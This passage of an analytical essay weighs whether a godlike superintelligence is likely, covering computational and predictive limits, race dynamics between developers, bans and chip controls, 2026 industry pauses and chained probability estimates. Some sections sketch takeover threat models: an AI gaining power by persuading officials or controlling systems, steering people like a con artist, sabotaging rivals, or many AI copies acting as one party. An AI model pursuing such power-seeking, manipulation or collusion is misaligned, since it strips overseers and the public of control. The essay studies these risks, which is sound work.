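| 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, 128 bits each | 8 × 10²⁰ | 8 times as much |

The last row uses the assumptions of a preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which counts only the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication, and concludes that the brain uses just 1.26 times the minimum energy. The brain is that efficient only if nerve tissue really does the equivalent of erasing 128 bits in each calculation. Sandberg says of such estimates that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

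The physicist Lawrence Krauss had argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses. In reply, Sandberg pointed out that a machine need not work the way a brain does. For example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds.

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, it would run on very little power. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. So although Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for computation, it doesn't cap intelligence. The minimum also doesn't apply to reversible operations, which lose no information.

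In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates a limit that also applies to reversible operations. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy *E* at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, *mc*², it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Sandberg cites 10¹⁸ as one median of published estimates for the brain. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers Lloyd's limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. Even the serial limit is more than 10²³ times the brain estimate.

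Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach these limits. His computer would have to turn all of its matter into usable energy and keep complete control over that energy. Physics allows computers much more powerful than the brain, but we can't infer from this how much of that power anyone can use, or what a given amount of computing would achieve.

### Limits on prediction

More computing helps surprisingly little with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. If we start with measurements a thousand times as precise, the error needs about ten doublings to get back to where it would have started, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The thousandfold improvement therefore adds only ten days of useful forecast. In general,

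extra days = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision).

| Improvement in measurement | If errors double every day | If errors double every five days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 extra days | 17 extra days |
| 1,000 times | 10 extra days | 50 extra days |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 extra days | 100 extra days |

In an early model of the atmosphere, reported in 1966, errors doubled every five days. If errors of every size doubled at the same rate, better instruments could extend the forecast indefinitely. But small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement adds less time than the one before. If successive improvements added four days, then two, then one and so on, the total could never exceed eight.

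This is how weather prediction can have a limit even in principle, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in the 1960s. Penn State describes a study that puts the limit at about two weeks, four or five days beyond what forecasters can manage now. That figure may be too low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), researchers adjusted the starting conditions of a machine-learning weather model and obtained accurate forecasts of past weather for at least 33 days. But they used records of the later weather to find those conditions, and finding them in real time remains an open problem. The same conditions also produced a smaller improvement in a different model.

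*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) suggests that chaos could limit an AI's power over people. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. If this makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Heninger and Johnson say nobody yet knows how much chaos in the brain affects what people do.

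Even a large effect might not protect us. A reader replying to a forum copy of *The Power of Intelligence* points out that people cope with weather they can't predict. A good pinball player can't calculate the ball's path far ahead either, but she keeps it where her flippers can control it. A con artist doesn't need to know what his victim will say next week, because he can adjust his story as they talk. This kind of steering depends on frequent contact, so it fails if the victim stops answering the phone. Another reader notes that it also gets harder when other people are steering the other way.

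### Problems too large to search

Some problems are too large for any computer to solve by checking every possibility. A plan with 10 yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions, and one with 400 has about 10¹²⁰. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations. Making a computer a thousand times faster would let it handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

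Clever methods can often avoid most of the search. But most computer scientists believe that for some problems whose solutions are easy to check, no method finds solutions quickly in every case. This conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, has not been proved. Raye observes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that if it is true, it holds for every possible reasoner, including a superintelligence.

But people face the same limit, and an AI doesn't need the best possible plan to have a better one than ours. Chess programs have been beating world champions for years without solving chess. Intractability would protect us if human planners were already close to the best anyone could do in practice, but the chess programs are a reason to doubt that.

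### Hutter's upper bound

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He scores an agent between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all environments, giving simple ones more weight. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. No computer can run it, but real agents could get closer and closer to its score.

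At face value, a maximum intelligence score rules out an intelligence explosion. In a world of only tic-tac-toe, anyone who had learned perfect play would be as intelligent as possible, and faster computers would not help. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes so much computation that players in a chess-only world could keep improving for a very long time. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum in the real world, but he says he can't rule it out.

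As in Chalmers's argument, the result depends on the scale. We could replace an agent's score, *I*, with 1/(1 − *I*). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the maximum score of 1 becomes infinite. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but adds that even a tiny difference in score might determine which agent survives or holds power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. A limit on intelligence therefore doesn't imply a limit on one agent's advantage over another.

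He also asks what an explosion would look like to a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world. If faster computers sped up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants would notice only that everything outside the simulation seemed to slow down. If the extra computing power went into creating more inhabitants, no individual would become more intelligent. People outside might at first see thought speeding up, but would soon be unable to follow it and might not be able to tell it from random noise. He considers an explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms.

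Whether the explosion goes inward or outward matters more for human power. In an inward explosion, the programs turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and people outside can just watch. In an outward explosion, the programs turn more and more matter into computers, and people have to compete with them for it, which Hutter expects people to lose. An inward explosion could therefore produce superintelligence without an AI god, if the programs left the rest of the world alone.

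### Winning without being perfect

None of these limits rules out a godlike AI, because a system doesn't have to be omniscient to defeat us. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that "dominant doesn't mean perfect". Another reply to Heninger and Johnson describes an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed and supplied with robot bodies. This AI couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but few people would expect a government to defeat it.

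But that AI already has its robots, so the example assumes the step from intelligence to power that line 2 is supposed to establish. A newly built superintelligence would start with whatever its developers gave it, and would have to get anything else it needed before someone stopped it. The open research questions listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) include how intelligent a system must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage and what that advantage would look like.

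Nuclear deterrence could limit the power that superintelligence gives a state. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Suppose an enemy can launch 1,000 warheads and a defence designed by AI stops 99% of them. The remaining ten could still destroy ten cities, which might be enough to deter an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly" that ends it, for example through a nearly perfect missile defence.

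Deterrence works less well against the AI itself. A program running on computers in many countries has no capital city to threaten, and may be hard to identify as the attacker. It might also gain power without fighting, by persuading officials or controlling systems they rely on. Human defences depend largely on how early people notice and how much control they have already given the AI. A government that could still run its army and electricity grid without the AI would be much harder to defeat than one that couldn't.

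### One AI or many

Even a superintelligence that could defeat every human institution might have rivals. Bostrom calls a world without rivals a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him defining it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be an AI or a world government.

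Whether one AI could get that far ahead depends on how fast capability grows compared with the time gap between developers. If capability doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead has a system twice as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable. A fast explosion therefore makes a single dominant AI more likely.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any single step would be decisive. A very advanced AI might easily defeat opponents equipped with today's systems, but its real opponents would have systems only slightly behind it. The newsletter Understanding AI likewise expects "a pluralistic and competitive economy" rather than a singleton. However, the leader could use a temporary advantage to stop everyone else, for instance by sabotaging their computers, though its rivals could try the same thing before the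 leader was ready.

Having many AIs would not necessarily leave people in charge. If ten superintelligences kept one another in check, none of them could rule alone, but people might still be unable to resist any of them. Hutter expects competition between such agents to favour those that pursue resources, whatever their original goals. People would have some protection if a few of the strongest systems reliably acted on their behalf. Otherwise they might be like a small country surrounded by rival empires, which can survive for a long time but has little say in what the empires do.

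Having many AI systems also doesn't guarantee that they will restrain one another. A developer can run a million copies of one model, and if they all have the same goals, they may act as a single party. Ten different models might do so too if one person controlled them all or if they gained more by cooperating than by competing. Rival AIs can hold a superintelligence in check only if they are comparably capable and have goals that give them a reason to oppose it.

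## Whether competition makes superintelligence unavoidable

Superintelligence could be possible and still never arrive, because people might decide not to build it. All the arguments so far allow for this, since they hold only if there are no defeaters. To conclude that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, we need the further premise that no defeater will prevent it permanently. The usual argument for this premise is that competition makes stopping too risky, because if one company or country stops, another will carry on and overtake it.

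### From "can happen" to "will happen"

Vinge gave a bold version of this argument in 1993. He wrote that work towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected competition to defeat milder controls too, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, and people would prefer the version without the rules. A ban on AI might also not be enough, because Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from changes to human biology.

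The argument works well for most automation. A company that refuses to use better accounting software will probably lose business to one that uses it. The argument works less well for the final step of building a superhuman machine. Vinge himself says in his paper that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. If he is right, the first country to build one would not get to use it, and it isn't obvious what that country would gain.

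In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2012) called a related claim the Inevitability Thesis. It is the claim that the creation of an unfriendly AI+ is unavoidable, where "unfriendly" means that its goals are opposed to ours. In the strong version, the machine will also be able to achieve those goals, while in the weak version people may be able to contain it. The alternatives are that developers build a friendly AI+ or that nobody builds AI+ at all. Danaher was pessimistic because he thought that if a technology is feasible, might bring a strategic advantage, and people have an incentive to create it, then someone probably will. That rule is sensible, but it supports only the conclusion that the technology will probably be created, not that its creation is unavoidable.

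Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding decisions can change only the order in which capabilities arrive. Bostrom's reason is that progress in other fields makes a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

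Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continues. This would happen if the world kept doing science but never lifted a ban on superintelligence. Using the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail therefore assumes the conclusion. Bostrom doesn't use it this way, and he adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. People could learn how to build a superintelligence and then decide against it. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it would be true even if superintelligence took another ten thousand years.

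### When it pays to race

We can use game theory to check whether competition really leaves developers no choice. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
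| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes the situation correctly, Vinge's pessimism is justified unless someone changes the payoffs.

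The 4 in the table assumes that a lone racer wins something worth having. Katja Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, disputes this. In an ordinary arms race, one side can pull ahead and win. In a race to build superhuman AI, she argues, the winner may be the AI itself. Suppose this danger reduces the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5:

| | B holds back | B races |
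|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still does better by racing if B races. But if B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2.5 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, because neither developer gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, so the payoffs alone no longer determine the outcome, which also depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

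If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer that is 60% confident its rival will hold back does better by racing, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Governments could also change the payoffs. In the first table, a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other developer does. If inspectors caught only half of those who raced, the penalty would have to be more than 2. Repetition can have a similar effect. A developer that breaks an agreement gains one point now, but if its rival responds by racing forever, it loses one point in every later round. Breaking the agreement then gains it nothing overall if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But people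 who want to win the race hope that the first superintelligence will give its owner a permanent advantage, and in that case there may be no later rounds.

### How much safety a race would cost

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far developers would cut back on safety to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

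A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* represents enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

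*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of ½, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, they give these chances of a disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
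|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples having fewer teams does too. But knowing how capable the teams are makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival just behind has a reason to cut corners. The danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. If *µ* is 4 instead of 1, the figures in the first row fall to 0%, 8% and 23%.

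Every team in the model takes part and one of them always wins, so the model can't be used to determine whether a race is avoidable. It also gives some support to the first payoff table. A developer whose rivals had really stopped would have no reason to cut corners, so its payoff could be close to 4. The second table requires a danger that remains when nobody is in a hurry, for example because no one knows how to control a superintelligence, however slowly it is developed.

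### How long a ban can last

Even if every major government agreed to a ban, the ban would have to hold every year. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year has about a 64% chance of failing within 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance of failing within 50 years is about 5%, but over a thousand years it rises to about 63%.

Any constant risk that the ban fails adds up to near certainty if we wait long enough, but the risk might not be constant. If it started at 2% a year and halved every decade as inspectors became more experienced, the chance that the ban would *ever* fail would be only about one third. The yearly risk could also rise if the technology became cheaper and easier to hide. One failure wouldn't lead straight to superintelligence, because the builders would still need time, and other governments might find them and stop them.

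In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) objects to reasoning from what happens eventually to what we should do now. Human extinction is inevitable on a long enough timescale, if only because of thermodynamics, but nobody takes this as a reason to hasten it. He suggests replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. We can test the claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable against what companies and governments are doing. A ban that failed after 50 years might still have been well worth having, because it would have given people 50 years to learn how to control AI.

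A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After five years, the same system takes 10²⁶/3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³ operations, and after ten years fewer than 2 × 10²¹. A government that set its limit just below 10²⁶ and kept it there would soon permit the systems it meant to prevent. It could lower the limit by two thirds every year, but more and more ordinary computing would fall under the law.

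The threefold figure comes from a period when companies were spending enormous sums on AI research, with much of the money going to experiments on large systems. A ban on large systems would probably slow the search for better algorithms, so the limit might weaken more slowly than the example suggests. But if the ban didn't restrict chip production, computing power would keep growing. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, there would be almost 400 times as much after five years. If the ban then collapsed, AI progress could leap ahead suddenly instead of returning to its old pace.

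### The case that people can stop

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) notes that if you fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, you can try to build a safer machine first or try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. She thinks the second option deserves at least some consideration. She also argues that restraint isn't radical, since people have held back from extremely valuable technologies before.

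Borretti argues that AI is unusually easy to hold back because a lone genius with a laptop can't build it. By his count, only two companies are really at the frontier, both in the same city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The count is debatable, since Google also builds leading models, but even three or four companies are few enough to inspect. He says only the United States and China are in the race, whereas even North Korea managed to build nuclear weapons.

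He also answers the argument that superintelligence is too valuable for anyone to turn down. People would not receive the value if they lost control of the machines, and societies often give up valuable things out of caution. His main example is nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere". This is an exaggeration, since reactors still produce about a tenth of the world's electricity, but strict regulation has prevented many countries from building as many reactors as they could have.

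Borretti expects China's leaders to understand the danger as well as anyone else. Both sides would then have an interest in cooperating, as in the second payoff table. But two governments can both fear superintelligence and still disagree about how likely a disaster is. If one of them thinks it can control the machine, it still faces the payoffs in the first table.

The record of past bans is mixed. Most countries have joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme until the early 1990s. The convention had no inspectors, and other governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected.

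Bans on cloning people have worked better. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, falls in between. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no rush of edited babies followed.

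These examples refute the idea that people always do whatever technology allows. But human cloning offers no obvious military advantage, so it doesn't meet Danaher's conditions, and He's experiment harmed few people at most. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because many countries had a strong reason to want them. Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland were once interested, and none has a bomb today. Restraint has kept the number of nuclear powers to nine, but limiting the number of superintelligences would not be enough if a single one could become an AI god.

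Governments could enforce a ban through the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones used for training AI. A handful of governments could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory and require buyers to accept inspections. Biological weapons, which a small laboratory might be able to make, have no comparable bottleneck.

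So far, governments have used this power mainly to compete. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions slow China but not the United States, and they give China a strong reason to build its own supply. Smugglers have got around the controls, and customers abroad can rent chips over the internet without importing them. A shared limit would need much wider cooperation than an export ban, but the same machines and factories would make it easier to enforce.

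Eliezer Yudkowsky once told the science journalist John Horgan that, even as King of the World, he didn't see how a law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers, unless he had magical powers or an "utterly unshakeable regime" (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). But in a 2023 essay for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He and Nate Soares repeated the call for an international treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

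The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Yudkowsky's doubt was about ordinary computers, which are everywhere, while the leading models of 2023 needed thousands of specialised chips in one place. The falling limit is meant for a time when such models no longer need so much hardware. Someone can also call for a treaty because he thinks the alternative is extinction, without thinking that governments are likely to sign one.

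### What happened in 2026

Developers and governments faced these choices repeatedly in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge would have predicted this. But we can't tell from it which payoff table is right, because in both tables the best response to a racing rival is to race.

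OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain with the first table. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

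Nobody had forced the company to do this. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He admitted that the rules of racing oblige every driver to slow down, and that AI companies had no such agreement.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He didn't want companies to stop, because not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The second reason is also Vinge's, but Amodei uses it against stopping, not against slowing down.

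On 30 November he went further, saying that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and would postpone it again if safety and security had not improved enough by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a second measure, a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

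Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days whenever a new model is much more capable than the last. This would set a minimum generation time for self-improvement. Even if training took no time, a developer could get through only about four to six such generations a year. This would rule out singular growth, as any minimum generation time does, but it would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

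Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to a cap on computing power. A capability threshold doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, but regulators need a reliable way to measure capability, ideally before training ends. He says voluntary measures aren't enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

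OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own figures.

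A promise like this is most useful if rivals can check it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. OpenAI's chief scientist has also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The race model also implies that teams may take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. In the second payoff table, a developer needs to know whether its rival is holding back, and a capability score is at best indirect evidence of that.

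Holding back may also cost companies less than the payoff tables suggest. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying users. Slower development could therefore make the company more profitable. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a slowdown would also consolidate the power of the largest laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. If so, the leaders would find restraint easier to sustain than in the first table, but companies further behind would have a strong incentive not to hold back.

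Governments did less. In September, CBS News reported President Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The same month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use these talks to reassure each other, but they have not agreed to any limits.

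The events of 2026 count against the claim that no competitor will ever slow down unless a rival does. They are much weaker evidence that people can prevent superintelligence, because the pauses lasted weeks or months, only a few companies took part, and none of them has proposed to stop competing. A company might accept a short delay that it expects to make up later and still refuse to stop for twenty years.

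### Can the belief make itself true?

In the second payoff table, a developer should hold back only if it is more than two thirds confident that its rival will too. Two developers who each put the chance at 80% will both hold back. If a series of articles about the inevitable race lowers their confidence to 50%, both will start racing, and the articles will seem to have been right, even though the technology and the payoffs are the same as before.

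Borretti thinks something like this is already happening. Executives who believe superintelligence is inevitable conclude that their company should build it first, and national security officials conclude that their country has to beat China. Researchers worried about safety try to make superintelligence go well and never consider trying to prevent it. Borretti doesn't measure how much these beliefs matter compared with money or ambition, which could keep the race going even if everyone thought superintelligence was avoidable.

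A company that acts on this belief can also strengthen it in others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of competing at the frontier to show that responsible practices can succeed. He says this encourages other companies to copy its safety practices, but also to race towards superintelligence. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how adequate those practices are, and he thinks they are far from adequate.

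Believing that disaster is the default outcome can instead help prevent it, by giving people a reason to act. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The same reasoning applies to the chance that superintelligence arrives at all.

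None of this helps in the first payoff table, where racing is the better choice whatever a developer believes about its rival. Someone who thinks competition makes superintelligence unavoidable therefore has to show that developers face those payoffs. It isn't enough to say that everyone will race because everyone expects everyone else to. That prediction could come true, but its only support is people's belief in it, and good inspections could undermine that belief. If inspectors raised each developer's confidence that its rival would hold back from 50% to 70%, both would do better to hold back, without any change in what they stood to win.

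## How likely the premises are together, and who must prove what

To expect an AI god, someone has to accept five premises: machines can match and surpass us, self-improvement accelerates, resources suffice, great intelligence brings overwhelming power, and nobody stops the process. A person can find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. If each premise is 80% likely to be true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%.

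The probability given to each premise has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. Suppose someone considers five premises separately and gives each an 80% chance of being true. If a single fact, such as how hard intelligence is to engineer, makes the premises all true or all false, the chance that all five are true is also 80%. But if exactly one premise is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, that chance is zero. Five separate estimates of 80% are therefore compatible with any overall probability from 0 to 80%.

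The overall figure is the probability that this argument is sound. The conclusion can be more likely than that, because decades of steady progress might produce a godlike AI even if self-improvement never accelerated.

### Nielsen's range

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), split Vinge's forecast into three steps. Step A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. Step B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they are far beyond us. Step C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. Because C requires B and B requires A,

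P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen didn't argue for a single value at each step. He asked how low a reasonable sceptic and how high a reasonable enthusiast could go, then gave narrower limits for a moderate person:

| Step | Reasonable limits | Moderate limits |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level computers | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| B, if A happens | 10–90% | 20–80% |
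| C, if B happens | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Nielsen's main concern is overconfidence. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thinks that giving human-level AI a 1% chance would require a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, which nobody had. A 99% chance would require confidence that no unknown obstacle lay ahead and that civilisation would not suffer a major setback. Since he already includes that setback in P(A), discounting his result for a separate chance of disaster would count some defeaters twice.

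Most of the evidence since 2011 concerns step A. If human-level AI were certain, the moderate range would rise to between 6% and 64%, so someone who doubted the other two steps could still think the singularity is unlikely.

Nielsen's limits also depend on how he divided the claim. With six steps and a minimum of 10% for each, a reasonable sceptic could go as low as one in a million. Ignorance also does not always justify a probability as high as 10%. Because we have no idea which of a million lottery tickets will win, we give each one a chance of one in a million. Nielsen's minimum makes sense only for a step we have some reason to take seriously. The human brain provides such a reason for step A, but there is no comparable example for step B.

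### Too many stages

A long enough list of requirements can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. That one result doesn't prove that 2% was too low, but a candidate who has survived three stages has probably shown strengths that will help him in the fourth. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, his overall chance would have been about 14%.

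Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Besides forgetting to update after each success, people hesitate to call any stage nearly certain. If each of ten stages has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. A forecaster who modestly puts each stage at 90% gets about 35% instead.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a more recent example of a low forecast built from a chain of requirements. It reports an AI forecasting system's estimate of whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, as some philanthropists hope. The system gave a 7% chance, on the grounds that someone would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, finish the trials in time, persuade people to use the product and measure the result. Four requirements with a 51% chance each would give 7% if they were independent. But these requirements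 are linked, because a product that worked very well would attract more money and more users. The system may not have treated them as independent, so its forecast could still be right.

Estimating a claim's probability without splitting it can also mislead, because a vivid story can seem more likely than any of its parts. It is safer to split the claim in several ways and see whether the estimates agree. If an estimate falls from 30% to 2% when someone divides the same events more finely, it is mostly a result of the division.

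A step also becomes more likely if there are several ways to take it. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66% (1 − 0.7³). Forethought's estimates for the three feedback loops are 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which would give over 96% if the loops were independent. But the loops aren't independent, because they all need AI that can do research. If the same underlying facts decided all three, the chance that at least one would work could be as low as 80%. Extra routes to acceleration also don't make the premises about power and prevention more likely.

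### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and so needs extraordinary evidence. He thinks we should give the hypothesis a low probability until its defenders produce many excellent reasons for it, and that showing very fast growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it, isn't enough.

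Bayes' theorem makes the demand precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the prior is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and the evidence has a strength of 20. The odds become 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. The same evidence would raise a prior of 20% to 83%.

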